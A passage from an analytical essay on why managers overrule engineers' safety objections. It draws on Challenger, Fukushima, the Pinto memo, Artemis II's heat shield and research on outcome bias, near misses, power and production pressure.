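| November 1981 | One scorched ring in a field joint | Warm, humid conditions during assembly had left a pencil-wide hole in the putty | No damage: they expected chilled putty to solve the problem |
| February 1984 | Burned rings in three joints | Hot gas was reaching the rings through holes in the putty | Burning up to 0.090 inch deep |
| January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in two field joints, and heat damage to a backup ring | Florida had been exceptionally cold, and the backup had done its job | Some gas getting past the first ring |
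| April 1985 | A nozzle-joint ring that never sealed, and a burned backup | A weak leak test had missed a faulty ring | Burning of a backup ring, within tested limits |
| October 1985 to January 1986 | More soot and burned rings | The damage resembled earlier damage | Damage that no longer counted as an anomaly |

When senior officials cleared Challenger to fly on 15 January 1986, Mulloy's presentation listed no anomalies on the previous flight, although O-rings in both kinds of joint had burned. Eight days later, Marshall's tracking system recorded the O-ring problem as closed because Thiokol had a plan to improve the seals. Marshall's booster managers later said the closure was an error.

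One of NASA's precautions made the damage more common. Crews tested each joint for leaks by pumping nitrogen between the two rings. The putty could hide a leaking ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through the holes during launch. Nozzle-joint damage occurred on 12% of flights at the lowest pressure, 56% at the middle one and 88% at the highest, but nobody analysed the pattern.

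Thiokol's computer model was also reassuring, because it predicted that gas was unlikely to burn through both rings. But its data came from earlier flights and tests, none of which had ended in disaster. *The Challenger Accident* points out that such a model was bound to show no proof of a hazard.

Vaughan accepts that production pressure mattered. NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often. In her account, this pressure affected people before they consciously weighed anything, so halting flights for months of tests hardly seemed an option. It also affected the engineers who opposed the launch. On the night of the teleconference they set themselves a deadline, because expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without reviewing them together. NASA's managers then found errors in them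 that weakened the engineers' case.

She calls the splitting of information *structural secrecy*. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials relied on short briefings from the people who worked on each one, and could challenge only what those people presented. The teleconference, which linked three sites without video, had a similar problem. While Thiokol's group was off the line, its engineers did not know that people at the other two sites expected NASA to call off the launch.

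### Does this explanation excuse the people who decided?

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), the philosopher Robert Allinson accuses Vaughan of treating managers as parts of a machine that could not have behaved differently. She had written that, given the participants' cultures, a different decision about launching Challenger was unlikely. Allinson answers that people with the power to decide are responsible for their decisions, and that a manager who follows the rules may still be wrong to do so when lives are at stake.

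Allinson also argues that Vaughan's own evidence contradicts her view of the disaster as a mistake, because she wrote that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened" the agency's internal safety system. But those officials were not the ones who argued with Thiokol on the night before the launch. An executive who cut the safety staff may have had quite different motives from a project manager who misread a chart two years later.

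His best argument is that even a manager who sincerely thought the risk acceptable had no good reason to keep it from the crew. A representative of the astronaut office told the Presidential Commission that the astronauts had not known of any concern about the O-rings. A manager who judged the risk honestly may not have been indifferent to their lives, but he had no right to accept it on their behalf.

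Vaughan's 1998 article rejects part of what Allinson attributes to her. She writes that people must answer for actions that cause harm and that punishment is appropriate, but she objects that punishing one manager leaves his successor under the same pressures. This is a good answer to the charge that she excuses everyone. It doesn't support the claim that the decision could hardly have gone another way, because Lund could probably have stopped the launch if he had stood by his first recommendation.

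Her claim that nobody broke a rule is also open to question. After 1983 Marshall no longer had to report most problems with hardware that it alone was responsible for. But according to *The Challenger Accident*, it was still supposed to report problems with Criticality 1 parts, which included the field joint, to the Level II managers in Houston. The guidelines were unclear, and Mulloy and Reinartz could argue that they had resolved the matter at their own level. A deliberate breach is therefore hard to prove, though they may still have broken a rule.

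Boisjoly warned Lund in a July 1985 memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (Michigan Public, 2026). Vaughan maintains that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage to the boosters, not the loss of the shuttle, and that the one who feared the worst had said nothing on the call. This makes it easier to believe that the managers expected the shuttle to survive. Still, Lund knew that an expert on the seals thought people could die, and he needed a good reason to think otherwise.

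In her recent interview, Vaughan still describes NASA's decisions as consistent with its procedures. She also recalls a NASA lunch after the loss of Columbia, where a woman in tears told her, "I can't believe we did this again." A second disaster under different managers is hard to blame on a few bad people in 1986. It is weaker evidence against the calculator theory, because the later managers worked under similar schedules and could have had similar reasons to take a known risk.

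### What evidence would separate the two explanations?

Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose 90% of calculating managers would hide a damaging test result, while 30% of sincere managers would leave it out because they thought it trivial. Learning that a manager left it out then triples the odds that he was calculating. If those odds were one to four beforehand, they rise to three to four, so he is still more likely to have been sincere.

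Concealment most strongly suggests that someone knew the risk if they hid a fact from the person who could stop the work and knew why that person would want it. Private doubts are even better evidence, provided the decision-maker himself recorded them before the disaster. Doubts among his staff show that a warning existed, but not that he believed it.

Retaliation against objectors is harder to interpret. A manager who knows of a danger may punish an employee to keep it quiet, but one who believes the product is safe may do the same to someone he considers a nuisance. Another possible sign that managers knew the risk is that they avoided it themselves while exposing others to it. Most managers never travel on what they build, so the fact that they weren't on board proves little unless they changed their behaviour after a warning.

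The last test is whether a manager kept to his earlier standards. If he suddenly accepts evidence he would previously have rejected, just when delay has become expensive, his sincerity is in doubt. Managers who gradually normalize a risk can pass this test, because each small step is consistent with the one before. Experiments on near misses examine that kind of drift more directly.

| Case and main decision-makers | Concealment | Private doubts | Retaliation | Protected themselves but not others | Consistent with earlier standards |
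|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger: Thiokol vice presidents, NASA project managers | They did not tell Level II or the crew about the dispute | Lund first advised against launching; nobody recorded expecting a disaster | None recorded before the launch | They were not aboard, as was normal | Partly: they relied on old arguments, but at a much lower temperature |
| Upper Big Branch: Blankenship and managers below him | Strong: guards warned of inspections, and staff kept hazards out of the official book | A senior official warned Blankenship of serious risks; no record that he expected an explosion | Strong: suspension, threats and a reported firing | Blankenship managed from a distance | Yes, but the standard was to tolerate known violations |
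| Deepwater Horizon: BP middle manager and rig supervisors | Little by those who ran the last test; Halliburton did not report a bad cement result | None known; Kaluza still defended his reading days later | None documented; contractors deferred to BP | No: the supervisors were on the rig | No: they explained away bad readings and accepted a good one |
| 737 MAX: Boeing programme managers | Boeing did not give the FAA the 10-second simulator result | Teal said he did not know the key facts; engineers had asked about them | Survey respondents feared it; none documented over MCAS | No evidence of it | No: Boeing did not repeat its sensor analysis after the redesign |
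| Titan: Rush, chief executive | Staff and passengers heard that the hull had only shifted in its frame | None recorded about the second hull | Strong: OceanGate fired and sued Lochridge | No: Rush piloted the last dive | No: the required safety factor fell from 2.25 to 1.25 |

Upper Big Branch fits amoral calculation best. Managers hid hazards from inspectors, so they must have known that inspectors would object. A senior official had told Blankenship how serious the violations were. According to Blanchard, Blankenship also made a remark about paying the fines that is almost a restatement of G > cF. But the evidence does not show that he expected 29 men to die. He may have treated the violations as a business expense while thinking an explosion very unlikely.

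Retaliation is clearest at Massey and OceanGate, the two companies whose chief executives were central to the decisions, but it may be better evidence of how much power an executive has than of what he believes. OceanGate's Rush died aboard his own submersible, so his treatment of Lochridge doesn't prove that he secretly agreed with him.

The engineers who discounted the warnings about the 737 MAX in 2016 apparently did not know that MCAS was a hazard, but Boeing and the FAA knew this after the first crash.

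The argument that decision-makers knowingly took the risk is weakest for Deepwater Horizon, at least regarding the last pressure test, because Kaluza and Vidrine were on the rig and would have been risking their own lives. Guide was safe in Houston when he rejected the extra centralizers, but nobody had warned him of a blowout.

Courts can compel evidence that historians cannot, but they rarely answer this question directly. Many offences require only *recklessness*, which means consciously disregarding a risk, and a reckless manager may neither want nor expect a disaster. Barbier's finding of willful misconduct applied to a BP subsidiary and does not show what any employee believed. An acquittal does not prove that a manager was sincere, because the prosecution may have failed to prove its case.

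### The Ford Pinto memo

For decades the standard example of amoral calculation was a memo about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. According to the usual account, which Vaughan gave in 1998, Ford weighed the cost of a safer design against the expected deaths, valued each life at $200,000, and found it cheaper to leave the car as it was. But she allowed that the people involved might have seen this as ordinary business in their industry.

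A year later the sociologists Matthew Lee and M. David Ermann challenged that account in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative*. Ford had addressed the memo to federal regulators in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale. It concerned a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The figures covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the American industry, and the $200,000 came from the regulators' estimate of what a death cost society.

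Ford's memo put the cost of compliance at $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million. It estimated that compliance would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, worth about $49.5 million in total. The memo valued each death at $200,000, an estimate of its cost to society, whereas an amoral calculator would have used the cost to Ford. Someone may reasonably think $200,000 far too low, or object to pricing lives at all, but regulators have to compare costs and lives in some way when they write safety rules.

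Lee and Ermann concluded that nobody at Ford had coldly decided to trade lives for money on the Pinto. Engineers in separate departments had followed the norms of an industry that did not yet have a federal standard for rear impacts. Their account resembles Vaughan's explanation of Challenger.

Even without the memo, there is evidence against Ford, whose own crash tests had shown that the tank could leak. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy burned in a Pinto. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Two years later an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three deaths in a different crash. The two juries applied different legal tests, and neither verdict depends on the popular reading of the memo.

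### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2008 the executives of Tokyo Electric Power Company had an estimate that a tsunami at their Fukushima Daiichi nuclear station could reach 15.7 metres. Engineers had produced it by applying a 2002 government earthquake assessment to the plant. The reactor buildings most at risk stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea.

Sakae Muto, a senior executive in Tokyo Electric's nuclear division, heard in June 2008 of an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In July he decided that the company should ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before it committed itself to new defences, and the plant kept running. Tokyo Electric gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant, causing three reactors to melt down.

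An honest executive who doubted a forecast would ask for a study, and specialists did dispute the 2002 assessment. But an executive could also ask for a study to postpone an expensive decision. His actions while he waits for the results are one way to tell these motives apart. If he thinks the question is open, he has reason to take cheaper precautions at once, such as making the buildings that house vital equipment watertight.

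Japanese courts disagreed about how much the executives should have foreseen. In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence in 2019, finding that the forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. An appeal court agreed in 2023. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025, after the third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

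Shareholders had meanwhile brought a civil case, and in 2022 the district court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court found the assessment credible enough to require action, and held that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgement in June 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami well enough to have a duty to shut down the plant.

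The executives had seen the estimate and were not convinced by it. The courts that ruled in their favour decided whether the evidence was strong enough to create a legal duty, which depends on the burden of proof as much as on anyone's state of mind. The rulings do not mean that nobody warned the executives or that they thought the plant was safe.

### Why the motive matters for remedies

A larger fine, or a better chance of collecting it, changes the decision of a manager who weighs the risk against the gain, but it has much less effect on one who sees little danger. Allinson recounts that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100. Suppose the penalty for a disaster is $1 billion. A manager who agrees with Feynman expects to pay an average of $10 million in penalties per launch, while one who believes the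 official figure expects to pay $10,000. Even if the penalty were a hundred times larger, the second manager would expect to pay $1 million.

The research on deterrence is mixed. Vaughan cites a study that followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found that prison had not made them less likely to offend again. Other researchers presented managers with hypothetical offences and found a deterrent effect in some situations, but people answering a questionnaire know that the conduct is illegal and don't have a boss waiting for an answer. Scholz, one of the two political scientists who described the amoral calculator, reports that workplaces became safer after regulators penalised them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference (Scholz 1997). One possible reason is that a penalty draws managers' attention to a hazard they had overlooked.

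Vaughan would have regulators visit more often, because outsiders notice things that insiders take for granted. She would also make top executives responsible for matching their production goals to their resources, even when no document shows that they ordered a violation. She warns that heavy fines can add to the financial pressure that caused the trouble.

Vaughan's approach works best with people who want to comply. Inspectors were often at Upper Big Branch, yet managers there still hid hazards from them. Vaughan accepts that frequent visits may teach some employees to hide problems more carefully. A regulator who mistakes a calculating manager for an honest one may go on giving advice for too long, while the opposite mistake may lead to punishing people without correcting what they believe.

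#### Incentives can change what people sincerely believe

The two explanations can both be true. A manager decides which results to question and when to stop looking, even though he rarely decides what to believe. If he accepts good news at once but asks for bad news to be checked, he can reach a convenient conclusion without lying to himself.

Suppose a test passes an unsafe machine 20% of the time. If a manager repeats the test whenever the machine fails, up to three tests in all, and stops at the first pass, his chance of wrongly concluding that the machine is safe rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the errors are independent. His procedure looks more thorough than a single test, and he may honestly report that the machine passed.

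The Deepwater Horizon crew accepted a reassuring pressure reading from the kill line after several alarming ones from the drill pipe. Rush was confident in OceanGate's submersible without tests that the company had declined to pay for. At Thiokol, Lund began to wonder what he had missed after NASA reacted badly to his advice against launching, though nobody had shown him new evidence about the cold. All of these men may have been sincere, but in each case it was easier to believe that the work could go on.

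This mixed view fits most cases better than either pure explanation, but it is harder to test because almost any sincere belief that happens to be profitable could count in its favour. The best evidence is unequal scrutiny, such as a manager who demands numbers from the objectors but accepts unsupported assurances from those who want to proceed.

Regulators may deter managers better by penalising them for skipping a required test or leaving a result out of a report than by punishing them after a disaster. A manager who has persuaded himself that a disaster won't happen will not worry much about the punishment for one, but he does know whether he has skipped a test or left out a result. The regulator can also penalise him for that before anyone is hurt.

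## What do experiments and company data add to the disaster histories?

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so cases in which a manager overrode an engineer and the machine worked mostly go uncounted. Because of this *selection problem*, the disasters that investigators study are not a fair sample of the decisions that managers make.

Suppose managers override an objection in 1,000 decisions, and 10 of those end in disaster. In another 9,000 decisions they override no objection, and 9 end in disaster. The disaster rate would be 1% after an override and 0.1% otherwise. Disaster would be ten times as likely after an override, even though 99% of overrides would end without disaster.

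An investigator who knows only about the 19 disasters can see that 10 of them followed an override, but can't calculate either rate. The same 19 disasters could have come from very different industries:

| Overrides (10 disasters) | Decisions without an override (9 disasters) | Disaster rate after an override | Disaster rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
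| 100,000 | 9,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

In the second industry, the disaster rate is the same with or without an override. In the third, it is lower after an override, perhaps because the engineers there object to almost everything.

Claims about near misses have the same weakness. A 2011 Harvard Business Review article, quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), reported that several near misses preceded every disaster it examined. But near misses may also precede long periods without a disaster.

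Even a full count would not prove that overrides cause disasters, because engineers object more often to dangerous plans. A better test would compare overridden objections with those that managers heeded. But when a manager heeds an objection, the operation doesn't go ahead as planned, so nobody learns what would have happened if it had.

A high success rate doesn't justify the overrides either. In the first industry, 990 of the 1,000 managers could correctly say that they went ahead and nothing happened. But heeding all 1,000 objections would have meant 1,000 delays and, if the delays removed the danger, 10 fewer disasters. If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the delays would have prevented ten times as much harm as they caused.

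### NASA's decision to fly Artemis II

In 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon and back in a capsule whose heat shield some experts thought unfit for a crewed flight. The mission, Artemis II, used the Orion capsule, which had flown around the Moon and back without a crew on Artemis I in 2022. The shield's material, Avcoat, is meant to char and wear away gradually as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere, but on Artemis I pieces broke off and left more than 100 cavities.

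According to NASA (2024), more than 100 tests showed that gas had formed inside the hot Avcoat and could not escape, so pressure built up and cracked it. Technicians had already attached the next capsule's shield before Artemis I flew, and that shield let even less gas through. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent team that reviewed the problem, told CNN that about 6% of the first shield's surface was permeable and that this part had not cracked. The second shield had no permeable areas (Wattles (2026), in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*). According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, NASA had made the second shield less permeable so that its bonds would be easier to test.

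NASA kept the heat shield but changed the re-entry path. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then descended, and gas had built up in the shield during this "skip". On a shorter, steeper path, the shield's Avcoat material would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the problem.

An official had said that the NASA administrator, the head of the agency, would make the final decision (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss*). Bill Nelson, then the administrator, announced the plan on 5 December 2024. His successor, Jared Isaacman, kept the plan after a three-hour meeting with critics on 8 January 2026. Both men were far more senior than the project managers and contractor's vice presidents who settled the O-ring dispute in 1986.

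The best-known objector was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher. He argued that NASA's computer model could estimate when cracks would start but not how they would grow, and that their growth could destroy the shield. Scientific American reports that he also objected to putting a crew on the new path before NASA had tried it without one. Dan Rasky, who had worked on heat protection at NASA for over 30 years, told Wattles that a shield shedding large chunks was already close to failure, even if the capsule survived.

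NASA had answers to some of this. Olivas accepted that the model could not predict crack growth, but it had reproduced the cracking on Artemis I and matched laboratory tests. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, said a structure beneath the Avcoat had briefly withstood re-entry temperatures in tests, though he still called the risk "moderate". The independent team agreed unanimously on the cause of the damage, according to AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update* (2024). Its chairman, Paul Hill, said he had at first expected to tell the engineers that their plan would never work (Stahl (2026), *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*).

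Whether NASA overrode the objections depends on whether it had resolved them. Stahl reports that two worried former astronauts met the engineers in January and afterwards appeared to accept the decision. That fits Olivas, who had serious doubts until the meeting, but not Camarda, who also attended and still opposed the flight. NASA's leaders had heard a specific technical objection from Camarda, and the part about crack growth remained unresolved. But he had left the agency in 2019, so no current employee responsible for approving the shield is known to have lost an argument over it.

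At the final readiness review in March 2026, Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, asked whether anyone had concerns or disagreed, according to KWBU (2026). The officials waited, and nobody spoke. Nobody had spoken on the Challenger teleconference either when Reinartz asked a similar question, so silence alone is weak evidence that everyone agreed. But the astronauts listened to this review and knew about the shield, whereas Challenger's crew had not known about the O-rings.

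The evidence of production pressure is mixed. When Nelson announced the plan, he stressed that it was important to land on the Moon before China and wanted NASA's contractors to feel "a shared sense of urgency" (SpacePolicyOnline's *More Delays*, 2024). But NASA had postponed the flight twice that year, partly to collect more data on the shield.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. In October NASA reported that the heat shield had lost char in nine spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said the shield had performed as predicted. Engineers were still testing samples of the material.

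### Why one safe return does not vindicate the decision

Camarda had thought the crew would probably come home. He told Wattles he was more afraid that NASA would conclude from a success that its way of making decisions was sound. Because he and NASA had made almost the same prediction, a safe return can't do much to show which side was right.

Suppose the critics put the chance of losing the crew at 5% and NASA put it at 0.5% (neither figure is real). Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right before the flight should have put the chance that NASA's was right at about 51% afterwards. By the calculation used for the shuttle's 24 launches, a single success rules out only a failure rate above 95%. Camarda had compared the flight to Russian roulette, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. With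 one bullet in six chambers, a player survives five times out of six, but surviving doesn't mean it was a good idea to play.

The state of the heat shield is much better evidence than the crew's survival. Before the landing, the Orion programme manager predicted some char loss, but less than on Artemis I. Finding nine spots of char loss instead of 103 would have been very surprising if the new path had made no difference. The result supports NASA's explanation of the damage and its choice of path, and weakens the objection that NASA's analysis was too crude to rely on.

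It is still unclear whether NASA knew enough in March to put people on board. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, declined to estimate the chance of losing the crew because the rocket had flown only once (Wattles, in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*). His caution is understandable, but without a stated level of acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence met it, even after the good result in April.

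People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this *outcome bias* in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which describes five experiments on undergraduates. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a seven-point scale. One was a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision higher when they read that the patient had lived than when they read that he had died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

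Twenty students is a tiny sample, but this finding has held up. Aiyer, Feldman and colleagues (2023) published their plan in advance, repeated the experiment with 692 people online, and found a larger effect than the original. In their version, each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could compare outcomes and adjust their answers. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports signs of the same bias in how pilots judge close calls.

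Outcome bias also affects how we read the disaster histories. Readers who know that Challenger broke apart will judge Lund and Mulloy more harshly than they would if it had landed safely. Commissioners and jurors are subject to the same bias. A fair test is whether we would criticise the decision if the shuttle had come back. We would still criticise accepting a recommendation in which the data were described as inconclusive. Guide's choice of six centralizers is harder to judge, because nobody had warned him of a blowout.

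### Do near misses make people bolder?

Vaughan attributed NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings to the normalization of deviance, which implies that people who survive a risk become more willing to take it again. Dillon and Tinsley tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

In one experiment, students and NASA staff judged a fictional manager who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. Some read that the mission had succeeded, others that the flaw had caused a problem but the spacecraft had survived because of a lucky alignment with the Sun, and others that the spacecraft had been lost. Both students and NASA staff made the mistake of rating the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and much better than the one who lost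 the spacecraft.

In the next experiments, Dillon and Tinsley looked at what people do after a near miss. Participants operated a Mars rover in a computer simulation and had to choose between driving through a likely dust storm and waiting. Everyone saw the same figures for the chance of a breakdown, but one group, chosen at random, also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That paragraph was the only systematic difference between the groups. Those who read it were more likely to drive, because the danger felt smaller to them even though they knew the same odds.

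Becoming bolder is not always a mistake. In the experiment the odds were known, so participants learned nothing about the risk by surviving earlier storms, but real managers seldom know the odds. Suppose a manager can't tell whether a storm disables the rover 1% of the time or 40%, and thinks the two equally likely. After three safe trips through storms, he should raise his estimate of the chance that the 1% figure is right from 50% to about 82%. NASA's mistake with the O-rings was different, because the crews of earlier flights returned safely but the flights also produced evidence of damage.

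How people describe a near miss also affects how much risk they take afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) defined a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, and tested reactions to hurricanes, cruises during hurricane season and deep-water drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and more care if they saw it as one that had almost happened. When soot reached a backup O-ring in January 1985, Thiokol described the event in the first way, explaining that the backup had done its job.

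The evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. However, Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study of real evacuations in South Carolina, which found no sign that Hurricane Bertha's near miss in 1996 made people ignore the warnings about Hurricane Fran later that year. Much of the research comes from one small group of collaborators, so independent replications would be valuable.

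Company data point to a similar split. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley followed American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each one with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines. The airlines had fewer accidents after an accident, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after incidents that gave no clear warning.

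Normalization of deviance therefore has some support, at least for near misses that people can easily mistake for successes. After Artemis I, by contrast, NASA spent more than a year investigating even though the capsule had landed safely and the data indicated that a crew would have survived. The missing pieces of heat shield were probably too conspicuous for NASA to count the flight as a success.

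### Does power make people ignore advice?

Rush heard Lochridge out for two hours and fired him days later. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments that might help explain such behaviour. A standard method in this research is to ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and measure how far they move towards it. If a person first guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 130, they have given the advice a weight of 30%.

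People who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as much as advice from novices, while people with little or no sense of power gave experts more weight. The powerful participants did this partly because they were more confident and partly because they felt they were competing with the adviser. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative, they too favoured the experts.

This 2012 paper needs independent support because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), by a separate team of Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison, Naomi Rothman and Jack Soll, had already reported much the same pattern. In one of its four studies, working professionals rated their own power while their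 colleagues rated how well they took advice. In the last study, people with more power also made less accurate final estimates.

The experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers decided who would feel powerful. The survey can't, since confident people who ignore advice may be more likely to win promotion. But the survey studies people in real jobs, whereas participants in the experiments have power for an hour and nobody's life depends on their answers.

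There is fair evidence that power makes people use advice less. This fits Rush's case but fits Thiokol's poorly. Lund gave way the evening before the launch because a more powerful customer disliked what he had said, which is nearly the opposite of a powerful man ignoring advice.

### Pay, earnings targets and who owns the company

Researchers can't assign chief executives to bonus schemes at random, so they compare companies and try to rule out other explanations. Two well-known studies use this approach to examine pay and earnings targets.

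A *stock option* is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Suppose the price is $100 and a risky plan is equally likely to move it to $150 or $50. Shareholders gain nothing on average. An executive with an option to buy at $100 makes $50 if the plan works and loses nothing if it fails, an average gain of $25. Options can therefore reward an executive for taking risks that don't benefit shareholders, let alone customers.

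Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, looked for this effect among nearly 400 chief executives of companies regulated by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options had more product recalls, after statistical adjustment for other differences. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives.

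Statistical adjustments can account only for differences that researchers have measured. A board may grant more stock options because it wants an ambitious range of new products, and new products probably need more recalls however executives are paid. Recalls are also an ambiguous sign of carelessness, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling.

Stock options seem to affect founders less, which is a reason not to generalise from OceanGate. This doesn't show that founders' products are safer. A founder may already own so much of the company that options hardly change what he stands to gain, or he may care about its reputation for other reasons. OceanGate was private and tiny, and money was not obviously what drove Rush to keep diving.

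Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) used a better comparison in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*. A company's share price often falls when its earnings miss financial analysts' forecasts, so managers who expect to fall slightly short may try to close the gap by cutting spending or working people harder. If they do, injuries should be most common at companies that only just met the forecast.

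Caskey and Ozel found in workplace records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration that injury rates were roughly a tenth higher at companies that met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. If busy periods alone explained the injuries, the companies that beat forecasts by a wide margin should have had the most. Companies that narrowly met forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger. The study wasn't an experiment, so companies that regularly hit their targets may differ from others in ways that the records don't show.

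Researchers can also study changes in a company's finances that have little to do with safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found that injuries rose when cash became scarce and fell when it became plentiful. Together with Caskey and Ozel's work, this is good evidence that production pressure harms safety, and it doesn't depend on testimony given after an accident.

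Companies report their own injuries, so the records probably contain errors. Massey reported about half of Upper Big Branch's accidents in 2009. If companies under pressure hide more injuries than others, the true effect of pressure is larger than measured. Injuries are also a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, as BP's record on slips and falls showed.

The evidence on concentrated control is thinner. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw compared workplaces before and after investment firms bought their publicly traded parent companies, using similar workplaces elsewhere as a check. Injury rates fell substantially after the buyouts and stayed lower. One plausible reason is that the new owners did not have to satisfy analysts every quarter. Concentrated ownership is therefore not always bad for safety. But a private equity firm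 can dismiss the chief executive, and nobody at OceanGate was able or willing to dismiss Rush, so the buyout results don't show what happens to safety under a chief executive whom no owner controls.

### What nobody has measured

None of these researchers observed a manager who heard a specific safety objection and rejected it. Their results make it more believable that near misses reassure people, that power makes people less receptive to experts, and that financial targets compete with safety. The results can't show whether the decision-makers in the disasters were sincere, and nobody in these studies tested the central claim that overriding an objection makes a disaster more likely than heeding it. Nor has anyone compared chief executives who keep safety decisions to themselves with those who leave them to managers further down. Rush and Blankenship are two prominent examples of the first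 kind, but investigators know about them because people died.

To measure the effect of overrides, companies would have to record every serious objection, what the manager decided and what happened next, even when nothing went wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold difference in disaster rates, such as 1% against 0.1%, they would need roughly 1,000 decisions to override an objection and 1,000 to heed one. Few companies make that many dangerous decisions, so they would have to pool their records. They could get an answer sooner by counting near misses, which are more common than disasters.

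People may not report near misses consistently, though. Madsen studied two decades of problems on NASA's uncrewed flights, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency emphasised safety less. The organisation that overrode its engineers most often might therefore record the fewest near misses.

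## What has stopped managers from overruling safety objections?

Organisations rarely record what happened to every safety objection, so most of the evidence that a remedy works comes from comparing accidents before and after a reform, or from observing the remedy in a single crisis.

### An engineer whose consent the project needs

*Independent technical authority* is meant to prevent overrides by requiring a project to get consent on technical safety matters from a person or office outside its budget and schedule. The project manager can still argue for going ahead, but he can't approve his own exceptions the way Mulloy did when he waived his own launch constraint before six shuttle flights.

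In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority for the shuttle. Its engineers would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund them, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board had seen managers undo weaker reforms. NASA made many of the changes recommended after Challenger, but it later handed more work to contractors and cut the staff who oversaw them, just as it came to rely more on the contractors' judgement.

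One reform made after Challenger backfired. NASA began to label problems within its past experience "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Managers came to see foam strikes as in-family, so they gave them less attention.

NASA now has three Technical Authorities: the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. Each places staff in the teams that run a mission. In SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*, Russ DeLoach, then the safety chief, says programme managers had "near unilateral decision making" at the time of the two shuttle accidents, and that nobody had enough authority to make them wait.

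### The Navy's record since Thresher

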